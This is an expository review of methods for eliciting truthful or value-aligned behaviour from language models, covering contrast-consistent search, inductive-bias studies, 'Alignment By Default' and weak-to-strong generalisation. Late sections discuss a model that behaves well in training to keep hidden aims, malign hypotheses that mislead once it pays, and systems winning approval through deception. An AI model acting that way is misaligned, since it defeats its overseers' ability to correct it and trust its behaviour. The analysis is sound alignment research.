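The Alpaca labels came from one person per pair, while the test used the majority judgement of four people, so noise in the single judgements may explain part of the method's lead there. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. A model can evidently represent a feature well enough to label it more accurately than the people who would otherwise label it.

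Wen and colleagues also used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, on those labels. It beat a reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6 percentage points, but one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. An assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model matched its human-supervised counterpart overall, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

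Another test compared the model's own labels with a set of correct labels, some of which the researchers had changed at random until the two sets were equally accurate. The model's own labels worked much better as examples in a prompt. Its mistakes probably follow a consistent interpretation of the task, which makes the set easier to learn from. If that interpretation is wrong, however, the mistakes are systematic and a rival rule can fit them.

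To find a limit, the researchers built pairs of poems in which only the better poem mentions the sun. When asked only which poem was better, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than guessing. It can surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in the question makes that word relevant to quality. A feature's prominence therefore depends on the question as well as on how easily the model can detect the feature.

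The consistency check would not protect the shop either. It rules out marking both "two years" and "three years" True, since the warranty can have only one length. Labelling answers by truth satisfies this, but so does labelling them by what the customer hopes to hear, which marks only "three years" True.

### An earlier search for truth

The idea of finding truth from consistency alone goes back to Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses a model's internal activations and leaves its weights unchanged. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for "No", so that the final word itself doesn't dominate. Finally,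 it fits a linear probe that maps each activation to a probability of being true, by minimising

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises it when both probabilities are high.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

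The formula doesn't determine which side of the probe means "Yes". The researchers took whichever assignment scored higher on the test set, so the evaluation used one bit of information from labels. They also found that the consistency formula was hardly necessary. They got 70.1% by taking the difference between the two activations for each question and splitting the questions along the direction in which these differences vary most, called the *first principal component*. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth was a prominent feature in these models. It was prominent at least on these datasets, where the two texts for a question differed in little else.

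### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency cannot identify truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a parcel, let p⁺ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let p⁻ be 1 − p⁺. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are 0, just as they are for a perfect truth detector. The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it. Which property training finds depends on the inductive bias.

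Their experiments showed that the bias can favour a feature other than the intended one. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The principal-component method sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points, sometimes with 100% accuracy.

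A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may have found what Alice believes, or, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may do something simpler and only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text. In a third version, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the answer Alice would give, while the other methods mostly gave the right answers.

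A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about truth, but truth was no longer the clearest division among them.

If a model had only a few features that behave like truth, people could list them and choose the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. To predict text from the internet, a model has to represent in some way what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and any coherent set of beliefs passes a consistency test.

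Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability partly in response to this criticism. It helped a lot on their tasks, where contrast-consistent search reached only 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. But a prominent feature other than the intended one can also make labels mutually predictable.

### Three harder tests

Standard benchmarks may make methods of this kind look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that in these benchmarks, truth is usually the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages.

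They tested prompting, contrast-consistent search, the principal-component probe and *easy-to-hard* probes, which learn from correct labels on an easier task, here comparing the sizes of numbers. In place of Internal Coherence Maximization, they used bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. It takes less compute and had produced about equally accurate labels in earlier work.

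In the first dataset, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers gave one of the two, chosen at random, an extra feature:

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation | A change of less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | A change of less than 2 points |

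The professor's opinion probably did the most damage because it is the most prominent of the three. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed correcting for such distractions by grouping the activations and subtracting each group's average. Canavan and colleagues found that this made little difference here.

They also tested cases where two features compete in real text. Each statement in a set of political claims has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers agreed more with the leaning labels, as they should. When it asked whether the claims were factually correct, the answers still agreed more with the leaning labels for every method except combinations of many principal-component probes. Similarly, when the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except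 bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity at least about as closely as sexual explicitness. So naming the intended feature in the prompt is not always enough, although it was for "harmless".

The second challenge was an imbalanced training set. If every solution in the set is correct, every text ending in "Yes" is true, so subtracting the average of those texts removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word "Yes". As expected, contrast-consistent search and the principal-component probe did much worse on such a set. The same argument applies when every solution is wrong, but in that case both methods did at least as well as on a balanced set, which the researchers could not explain.

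Imbalance matters in practice because harmful behaviour is usually rare. Canavan and colleagues tested how well models distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, using AUROC, the probability that a random malicious sequence gets a more suspicious score than a random safe one (0.5 is chance). When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. This probe never used the unbalanced set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it.

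For the third challenge, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They calculated

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores

which approaches 100% for an ideal method and is 50% if the two kinds of score have the same distribution. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Contrast-consistent search separated the mathematics from the politics instead of the true from the false. That mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, but a large set of unlabelled data from several sources could easily contain such a division.

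### What easy labels and ensembles added

The two "hopes" in the paper's title are ways to find a feature other than the most prominent one. The first is to combine 128 or 256 probes, on the theory that at least one of them tracks the truth. The unsupervised version gives a probe a positive weight if it agrees with the current combination on more than half of the examples, and a negative weight otherwise. The second hope is to add correct labels from the easy task. These labels can be used to train a probe to jointly minimise the consistency formula and its errors on the easy task, or to set the weight of each probe in a combination. Under the weighting that Canavan and colleagues used, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one with an AUROC of 0.5.

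Both ideas sometimes improved on the older methods, but neither was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining probes worked on the political claims but not on every other test. A vote also tends to select whatever feature most of the probes found, even if it is not the intended one.

Easy labels help connect the probe with truth, but they rule out only the rival rules that give different answers on the easy task. This follows from the earlier argument about separating examples. A comparison of two numbers, for instance, has no political leaning, so labels on such comparisons provide no evidence against a rule based on politics.

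Without labels for the real task, developers would also have no direct way to notice the failure. The outputs of a probe that tracks a professor's opinion are confident and consistent, and they are correct whenever the professor is right.

### How many counterexamples change the rule

Labeled examples that separate the intended feature from a more prominent one can lead a model to use the intended feature. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how many of these examples RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, needs. They trained their own versions on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion.

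Each of the 20 fine-tuning tasks paired one of four grammatical rules with one of five superficial ones. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence labelled 0 had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two properties. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing up to 1% of the 10,000 training examples with sentences that also had only one property and were labelled according to the grammatical rule.

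| Words in pretraining | Separating examples, out of 10,000, at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already partly under way at 0 |

These ranges combine tasks that differed a great deal. When the superficial rule was whether a sentence was in title case and the grammatical rule was whether it had an irregular past verb, the public RoBERTa needed 10 separating examples to choose the grammatical rule, while the versions pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. When the superficial rule was the presence of "the", the public version usually chose the grammatical rule without any separating examples. Almost no version of the model favored a rule based on sentence length.

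Warstadt and colleagues had first fine-tuned every model on each feature alone. Most could learn the grammatical features after little pretraining, although the smallest sets of text were not enough for two of them. The models needed far more text before they preferred those features. A model can therefore pass a test of whether it represents the intended concept long before it would choose that concept over a rival.

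### Measuring how easily a model finds a feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) used the pretrained model to try to predict how many counterexamples would be needed. They measured each feature's *extractability*, which corresponds to the invented bit lengths used earlier for the shop's rules.

The measurement is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels for a feature. A classifier trained on the first block of labels predicts the second, and bits are needed to correct its predictions. A classifier trained on both blocks then predicts the third, and so on. If the feature is easy to find, the predictions soon become accurate and the total number of bits is low. The researchers divided the total for the rival feature by the total for the intended one, so a ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to find.

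The first experiments used a small network without pretraining, which read strings of ten numbers. The rival feature was always whether the string contained a 2, and sending its labels with the help of a classifier took about 360 bits. When the intended rule was whether the string contained a 1, which took about 290 bits, 200 separating examples in a dataset of 200,000 (0.1%) were enough to remove all errors. When the intended rule was whether the first and last numbers were equal, sending the labels took nearly 400,000 bits, about twice as many as sending them without a classifier, because the early classifiers overfitted. In that case the network kept using the rival feature even when separating examples made up a large share of the data.

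The main experiment used pretrained models and 20 pairs of features in English sentences. In one pair, a sentence is grammatical if a word such as "ever" falls within the scope of a negation, and the rival rule only requires a negating word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" satisfies both rules. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains "not" but is ungrammatical, so it separates the two rules. The researchers started with 2,000 examples that fitted both rules and added separating examples at rates from 0.1% (about two sentences) to 50%. They recorded the lowest rate at which a model became almost perfect.

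That rate was lower when the intended feature was easier relative to its rival. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Models learned the intended feature without any separating examples when it was clearly easier, but needed a large share of them when it was much harder. The relative difficulty of the two features usually predicted the result better than the difficulty of either one alone, which matches the earlier finding that the difference in length between two rules decides a tie.

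Lovering and colleagues also mention a case outside their own tests, in which BERT learned to check sentence pairs for shared words even though 10% of the training examples with shared words contradicted that rule. In one of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, only ten counterexamples in 10,000 were enough. No fixed number of counterexamples is therefore safe without measuring how the model represents the two features.

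Neither study shows whether the number of separating examples or their share of the training set matters more, because each kept the size of its training set almost fixed. Only the number matters in the odds calculation, but the share may also matter in a real network, because training on examples that fit both rules can strengthen the rival rule before the network has learned much from the separating examples.

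The correlations don't prove that extractability causes the preference either. Yang and Park's city-map experiment is better evidence of causation, because adding the correct map to a model changed what it learned from the same labels.

### Agents, images and larger models

Pretraining changes which features are easy to learn, but some features are easier than others even without it. In the video game CoinRun, the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin started without a pretrained model, so the network's design and the training levels must have made "reach the end" the easier rule to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes similar results for images. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks usually relied on the one that a linear probe could read more easily before training. They sometimes relied on such a feature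 even when another predicted the label better.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied Lovering and colleagues' test to reinforcement learning and found a similar bias, so training with rewards doesn't remove the preference.

Much larger models can also change rules after only a few counterexamples, as Baines and colleagues' AI clerk did. The charter version switched far more completely than the profit version after the same number of counterexamples. This fits Lovering and colleagues' view that the evidence needed depends on the pair of rules, although Baines and colleagues did not measure how easily the model could extract either policy.

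Larger models and more pretraining may help with some rival features but not others. With more pretraining, RoBERTa relied less on capital letters and more on grammar. On TruthfulQA, Internal Coherence Maximization came closer to the results of correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model than with an 8-billion-parameter one. Superficial features may therefore become less of a problem as models improve. But the rivals that matter most for "be truthful" are what a professor believes or a customer hopes to hear, and a better model of text also represents these better, so more pretraining could strengthen them as well as truth.

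## Whether imperfect labels can point at what people value

Labels for whether an answer serves people's values always come from an imperfect source, such as ratings or what people have written, because nobody can look up the right label the way the shop can look up how long its warranty lasts. Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* argues that such labels might be enough anyway, because a pretrained model may already contain a concept of human values that the labels only have to point to. He gave this roughly a 10% chance of working at first and about a 5% chance over the long run.

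Wentworth's argument is only about learning, but people now use the essay's title for other claims too. *senses of alignment by default* lists several, including the view that ordinary commercial incentives will stop companies from deploying dangerously misaligned systems.

### The argument in four steps

1. Good prediction does not pick out values. Imagine a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It predicts everything they do, so it contains their values in the same way their bodies do. But nothing in it marks which pattern of molecules is the values, and Wentworth thinks that finding the pattern is the hard part.
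2. Predictive models form *natural abstractions*. A simulation of a forest doesn't mark the trees either, yet in many neural networks a single neuron, or one direction in the activations, responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that a network can't keep track of every molecule, so it keeps what helps to predict things far away. The exact position of a cell in a leaf makes no predictable difference at a distance, because noise in between wipes it out. An abstraction is natural if it summarises everything about a thing that matters far away, and if it doesn't depend much on what counts as far.
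3. Human values have a simple representation in such models. "Human" is a natural abstraction, and people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Wentworth gave this step about 70%.
4. A learner with imperfect labels will use that representation, because it predicts the labels well and is easy to find. Wentworth gave this 10–20%, assuming that the third step holds.

Multiplying the two figures gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate.

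### From trees to values

*Alignment By Default* cites as evidence a picture-generating network in which one unit seems to stand for trees. In the comments, Donald Hobson suspected that the unit stands for green things, since the grass looked brown in the picture with few trees. Wentworth replied that the generator was trained to fool a second network, which would easily have detected any confusion between trees and greenery. Hobson agreed that the concept of trees must be somewhere in the generator, but doubted that this one unit encodes it. Wentworth granted that the real encoding might be more complicated.

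With values, a mistake like this could be much worse. In the training data, people's values correlate with smiles, dopamine and perhaps money in the bank. A unit that seems to represent values might instead represent any of these, and Hobson expects that a system optimising such a signal hard enough would fill the universe with tiny smiley faces.

Another commenter asked whether trees are a natural concept only for a learner that sees pixels, not for one that receives sounds or the positions of atoms. Wentworth thinks the kind of data matters little. Information survives over a distance mainly because many channels carry copies of it, so learners with different senses should find much the same things worth summarising.

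The reviewer who compared labels to pointing at power outlets accepts part of this, but thinks that abstractions depend on the learner as well as on the world. Human brains look for patterns that recur, stay in one place and time, and consist of smaller patterns close together. Image networks do the same to a lesser extent, and the reviewer expects future systems to share these tendencies more strongly. If they didn't, and human concepts had no workable translation into a system's own terms, labels would have nothing to point at. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* concludes that aligning the system with people's full values would then be impossible.

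The fourth step also depends on how crowded the space of concepts is. The reviewer thinks prominence is a matter of degree, whereas Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are mostly discrete, with few very close together. He called this nonobvious and had not yet written up his reasons. Imperfect labels can work only if something like his view is true. Labels that are slightly off still indicate the right concept if the nearest alternative to "human values" is far away, but in a crowded space they would fit a neighbouring concept better.

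Wentworth's quick test for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually tell what you mean from a few examples, without a definition. Trees pass, and he thought that human values obviously do too. Evolutionary fitness may not, because people usually get it wrong until they see the formal definition. But a commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that people can also find an idea clear when nothing could match it. For example, a voting system that meets a few reasonable fairness conditions sounds simple, but Arrow's impossibility theorem proves that no system can meet all of them. Wentworth agreed, adding that no real data would support such a concept. So a few examples may convey what someone means by "human values" even if there is no one consistent thing for a system to pursue.

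### What the words "human values" name

The same reviewer distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. The first is whatever an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. The reviewer wouldn't recognise that from ten examples, and labellers presumably couldn't supply the examples.

The second is what people mean when they say "human values". A language model will have learned that from its text, and developers might not need labels to find it. They could give the model that phrase and see what becomes active. The reviewer expects this to fail, and thinks labels would probably fail too. The concept is also full of contradictions. A system that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase would probably produce displays of virtue and loyalty to one's own group, and do little to make the world better.

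The power-outlet comparison therefore fails for values. A stranger pointing at an outlet knows what he means, and you share the concept. With values, labellers either can't point at what they want or point at something they wouldn't want a powerful system to pursue.

Even one person's values can be ambiguous. Another commenter believes in eating less but also desires to overeat, so they alternate between binges and fasts. A system that inferred this person's values from behaviour might conclude that they sometimes want to overeat, though they endorse only eating less. More observations would not show which account is right, since both predict the same binges and fasts.

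Wentworth conceded much of this in a later comment on *Alignment By Default*. He is confident only that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident that the values themselves are, because they vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. He wrote that almost everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed this distinction. As worded, the essay's 70% was for a simple representation of the values, so his clarification weakens the third step.

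Wentworth had also considered doing without labels by inspecting a network and finding the values in it directly. One obstacle is that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for. Many methods assume a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a single score, but he doubts that human values have that form.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had also read the essay as saying that values are a natural abstraction, thinks her argument about description length survives the correction. Values should still take fewer bits to state in terms of people and promises than in terms of raw data. If they take 60 bits in those terms, the earlier formula gives 892 labels, compared with 227 for a ready-made concept (an invented 12 bits) and 6,992 from scratch (an invented 500 bits). But the labels now have to specify how the parts fit together, and every slightly different combination of the same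 parts is a possible rival.

### Human-like representations and fewer labels

An experiment in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) supports this weaker claim. It tested whether a learner needs less feedback about people's values if it judges similarity as people do. The paper's motivating example is a household robot whose owner penalises it for stealing candy. The robot should then avoid other things the owner considers harmful, without having to try each one.

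Their learner predicts the score of a new action from the scores of familiar ones, giving more weight to similar actions. With two familiar actions that are equally similar to the new one, the prediction is

predicted score = c_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c_old)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the scores of the familiar actions, c_new is the similarity of each to the new action, and c_old is their similarity to each other. Suppose both familiar actions scored −3, the worst possible score, and c_old is 0.5. If the robot puts c_new at 0.6, as people would, it predicts −2.4 and avoids the new action. If it puts c_new at 0.1, it predicts −0.4 and is more likely to try the action. An equally large mistake about c_old, putting it at 0 instead of 0.5 while c_new stays at 0.6, changes the prediction less, from −2.4 to −3.6. Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues derived the same pattern for larger numbers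 of actions, where misjudging how new cases resemble old ones causes larger prediction errors than misjudging how the old ones resemble each other.

They then collected human ratings, from 0 to 100, of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. The learner used one of several language models to measure how similar the descriptions were. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose an action from a set of 25 and received that action's human rating, plus a little random noise. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

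Learners whose similarities agreed more with people's got higher ratings and chose fewer actions with a morality score below 50, both during learning and on the new actions. Ratings also improved for nearly all of the ten qualities the researchers tried, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action is, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing the action. Human-like similarities were also not the best choice when the researchers replaced the ratings with the number of characters in each description. In simulations, learners whose similarities differed too much from the human ones did worse than a standard method that used no similarities.

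The similarities measured how related two actions are, not how good they are, so these results fit Wentworth's claim about the inputs to values better than his original claim about the values themselves. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers treated their average as correct. The only errors in the learner's feedback were random, so the experiment can't show what happens when the raters share a mistake.

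### The window between too poor and too good

Shared mistakes are the main difficulty for the fourth step. The labels have to be good enough for the learner to find that a concept of values predicts them, but poor enough that it doesn't find the better predictor, a model of the people who gave them. Wentworth calls this range a *window* and says it may not exist.

Suppose labellers approve or reject a model's answers. Of every 100 answers, 60 are true, 30 are wrong and hesitant, and 10 are wrong and confident. The labellers catch every mistake in a hesitant answer but always approve a confident one. Three rules compete, again with invented lengths:

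| Rule | Length | Labels it gets wrong, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 2 bits | 30 |
| Approve what is true | 12 bits | 10 |
| Approve what is true or sounds confident | 40 bits | 0 |

The last rule describes exactly what the labellers approve. If the learner expects 10% of labels to be wrong at random, each label that a rule gets wrong puts it 3.17 bits behind a rule that gets it right. "Approve what is true" overtakes "approve everything" after about 16 labels and leads until the labellers' own rule overtakes it after about 88. The window is the range between those two numbers.

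If the labellers' rule were only 16 bits long, no number of labels would put the truth ahead of both alternatives, because the labellers' rule would already be ahead of the truth by the time the truth overtook "approve everything".

A second group of labellers is also wrong 10% of the time, but at random. The next table compares "approve what is true" with "approve what is true or sounds confident" for both groups.

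| Labels | Confident mistakes always approved | The same share of errors, at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Truth ahead by 12 bits | Truth ahead by 41 bits |
| 100 | Truth behind by 4 bits | Truth ahead by 53 bits |
| 200 | Truth behind by 35 bits | Truth ahead by 79 bits |
| 1,000 | Truth behind by 289 bits | Truth ahead by 282 bits |

The two groups of labellers are equally accurate. The second group still rejects nine out of ten confident mistakes, so its errors average out as more labels are collected, whereas more labels from the first group add evidence for the wrong rule.

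Wentworth hoped that very noisy data might stop a learner from working out how people produced them. In this example, noise only delays that. If chance reverses another 30% of the first group's labels, and the learner expects this much noise, the window runs from about 102 labels to about 573. Both ends have moved by the same factor, so the developer needs more labels before the learner favours the truth, but can also collect more before it favours the labellers' rule. Wentworth accepts a similar limit in a reply on *Alignment By Default*, where he wrote that the strategy fails whenever a system reaches the true optimum of its objective, so it depends on weak optimisation or a shortage of data.

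Chris Leong's objection suggests that real windows are narrow. A model that predicts people well enough to have a concept of their values will also have separate concepts of what each group of people *says* about values. Labels based on what people say will fit these concepts better than the concept of their values, and there are so many of them that at least one probably fits very well. Wentworth expects the plan to fail for this reason, even if natural abstractions exist, and said this was basically where his 10–20% estimate came from. For a measure based on what people call ethical on Twitter, he thinks the closest concept is probably some form of signalling.

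Developers could try many kinds of labels and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. Wentworth's estimate assumes they do some of this. But choosing between systems also acts as an imperfect label, and it systematically favours systems that *look* good to the people choosing, even if those systems don't intend to deceive anyone. Wentworth considers this the most likely way for the plan to fail.

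Wentworth took the plan seriously despite the low odds because its best outcome is unusually good. A system that pursues a roughly correct concept of human values would build a successor with a more precise version of it, whereas one that pursues approval would build a successor that is better at getting approval, including by deception. Developers would have no sure way to tell which system they had.

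### Rules that agree until it matters

A model can also understand what people want without pursuing it. In the discussion of *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that if the intended concept is a natural abstraction, training is less likely to give a model a crude approximation of it as a goal. Evan Hubinger replied that this doesn't help if the model uses the concept only to predict how people will judge its behaviour. A model with other aims could behave well during training to keep those aims, and a clear concept of what its trainers want might make such behaviour easier to learn. Wentworth mostly agreed, though he classed the problem as one of faulty objectives and training data.

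Kosoy worries about what she calls *malign hypotheses*. These are explanations of the data that contain their own agent, which predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve its purposes. Wentworth answered that such a hypothesis starts with limited influence and loses some whenever it predicts worse than its competitors, until none is left. Kosoy replied that it could use all its influence on one irreversible action, such as making the AI modify itself into something malign.

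No possible observation contradicts the hypothesis that the user's real values are completely alien and the user is only acting human, as if on the set of *The Truman Show*, so more labels don't count against it. A learner that preferred simple rules would usually rank this hypothesis far below the ordinary explanation, but Kosoy does not think that pretraining offers much protection. For some other training methods, she suggests asking the user whenever the leading hypotheses strongly disagree. That is less of a safeguard in value learning, where the AI might be able to manipulate the user's answer.

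Kosoy thinks this danger exists in any learning system. But the learner in the exchange weighs complete hypotheses about the world, and it is unclear how well that describes a neural network.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Researchers can use labels with known errors to test the fourth step without deciding what human values are. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a small model learns a task and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A stronger pretrained model learns from those labels. The rule "answer as the small model would" fits these labels perfectly, so the stronger model can become much more accurate than the small one only if it learns the intended rule instead, even though that rule fits the labels less well.

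Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models from the GPT-4 family. They measured

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

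When a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, ordinary fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to answer confidently, even where it contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. But ordinary fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the closest of the tested tasks to learning values. In some runs, as with a learner past the upper end of the window, the student's true accuracy peaked early and then fell as it began to copy its teacher's errors.

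Colin Wei and colleagues had already described conditions for such corrections in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020). The central condition is *expansion*, which requires any fairly small set of inputs from one class to have a much larger set of neighbours in that class. Two inputs are neighbours if a small change turns one into something close to the other. Neighbours must also rarely belong to different classes, the teacher must not be wrong too often, and the student must give neighbours the same answer.

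Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of a class, and the neighbourhood of those mistakes is four times as large. A student that copied all of the mistakes and gave neighbouring examples the same label would be wrong on at least 40% of the class. The teacher was right on at least 30% of the class where the student is wrong, so the two would disagree there. The correct rule disagrees with the teacher on only 10%, so it fits the teacher's labels better than the student's rule does.

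Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) adapted this argument in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their version requires a set of mislabelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours for the student to detect the conflicting labels. They also proved a related result for inputs that the teacher doesn't label.

Random errors easily meet this condition, because most of the inputs around each mistake have correct labels. If labellers mistakenly approve confident wrong answers, meeting the condition depends on how the student represents answers. If it represents confidence more strongly than truth, a confident wrong answer's neighbours are mostly other confident answers, which the labellers also approved, so the nearby labels don't reveal the mistake. If it represents truth more strongly, the neighbours are hesitant wrong answers, which the labellers correctly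 rejected, and the student can correct the mistake. The same labels can therefore work for one pretrained model and fail for another.

More recent results also tie copying to what the teacher and student have in common. In *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), Yijun Dong and colleagues analysed linear regression on fixed features, where a teacher's errors come from having learned from too few examples. The student inherits the part of the error that lies in features it shares with the teacher. The part in features that only the teacher uses acts as noise, and its effect on the student shrinks as the teacher labels more examples. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where students gained more when they and their teachers had more complementary knowledge. The paper also found that models'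 mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a student may be able to correct fewer of a stronger teacher's mistakes.

Size alone doesn't protect a student model from consistent errors. In 2026, Baines and colleagues trained a very large model as an AI clerk, and it largely stopped following its charter when 2% of its demonstrations consistently followed the rival policy.

Labels from people may be harder to learn from than equally accurate labels from a small model. A large model is unlikely to have learned how one particular small model goes wrong, but its pretraining data contain many human mistakes and descriptions of them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues gave this as a reason why their experiments might overstate how well human supervision would work. In the example of the window, the labellers' rule took 40 bits. A model pretrained on thousands of accounts of people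 trusting whoever sounds most certain might need far fewer bits for that rule, and the window had already closed at 16.

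## Choosing labels that separate the candidate rules

Suppose eight candidate rules fit the labels so far, and one of them is the intended rule. If four rules give one answer to a question and four give another, a correct label removes four. A second question can split the remaining four into two pairs, and a third can split the remaining pair, so three correct labels are enough to identify the rule. If each question only separates one rule from all the others, the search can take seven labels.

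Random labelling does much worse when the rules rarely disagree. If the last two rules differ on 1% of inputs, it takes an average of 100 random labels to find an example that separates them, and a set of 100 contains none 37% of the time. It takes 299 labels to have a 95% chance of finding one. Someone who knows where the two rules differ can label one of those inputs and needs no others.

Labeling errors increase the number of labels needed, but not by much. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, three questions that each halve the set of candidate rules lead to the wrong rule about 14% of the time. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer lowers this to about 2% and requires nine labels in total.

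### Asking where the rules disagree

John Maxwell proposed this kind of questioning for cases where two explanations fit the labels equally well, as in his earlier example of effective altruism and having many grandchildren. He thought it would not be too hard for a system to find the cases where the explanations disagree and ask people about those. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the learner chooses the inputs that people label.

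Maxwell also warned about what such questions might be. He imagined a very advanced system trying to tell whether a person is an altruist or an egoist who behaves well but would give in to a strong enough temptation. Ordinary questions don't separate the two, so the system presents an extremely enticing scenario in which the person becomes dictator of the world.

A system that ranks questions only by how much it will learn ignores how a question affects the person answering it. The answer might also be misleading, since people who give in to temptation may still believe they should resist it. Maxwell offered the scenario as an example of a failure that isn't obvious, the kind he worried about most because he expected obvious failures to get plenty of attention.

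### Asking where the model is unsure

Nobody can list all the rules that a neural network might learn, so active learning often uses the model's own uncertainty instead. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested a simple version called *uncertainty sampling*:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a small labelled set.
2. For each input in an unlabelled pool, find the probability that the model gives to its most likely label.
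3. Ask people to label the inputs where this probability is lowest.
4. Add the new labels, retrain the original model on the whole set, and repeat.

One test used photographs of land birds and water birds, edited onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training photographs, so "classify the bird" and "classify the background" nearly always agreed. Uncertainty sampling picked the mismatched photographs much more often than chance. On a test set where half the photographs were mismatched, it was 11 percentage points more accurate than random sampling with the same number of labels, and it matched random sampling's final accuracy with a fifth of the labels. The saving was smaller on three other datasets, where random sampling needed between 1.3 and 1.8 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling.

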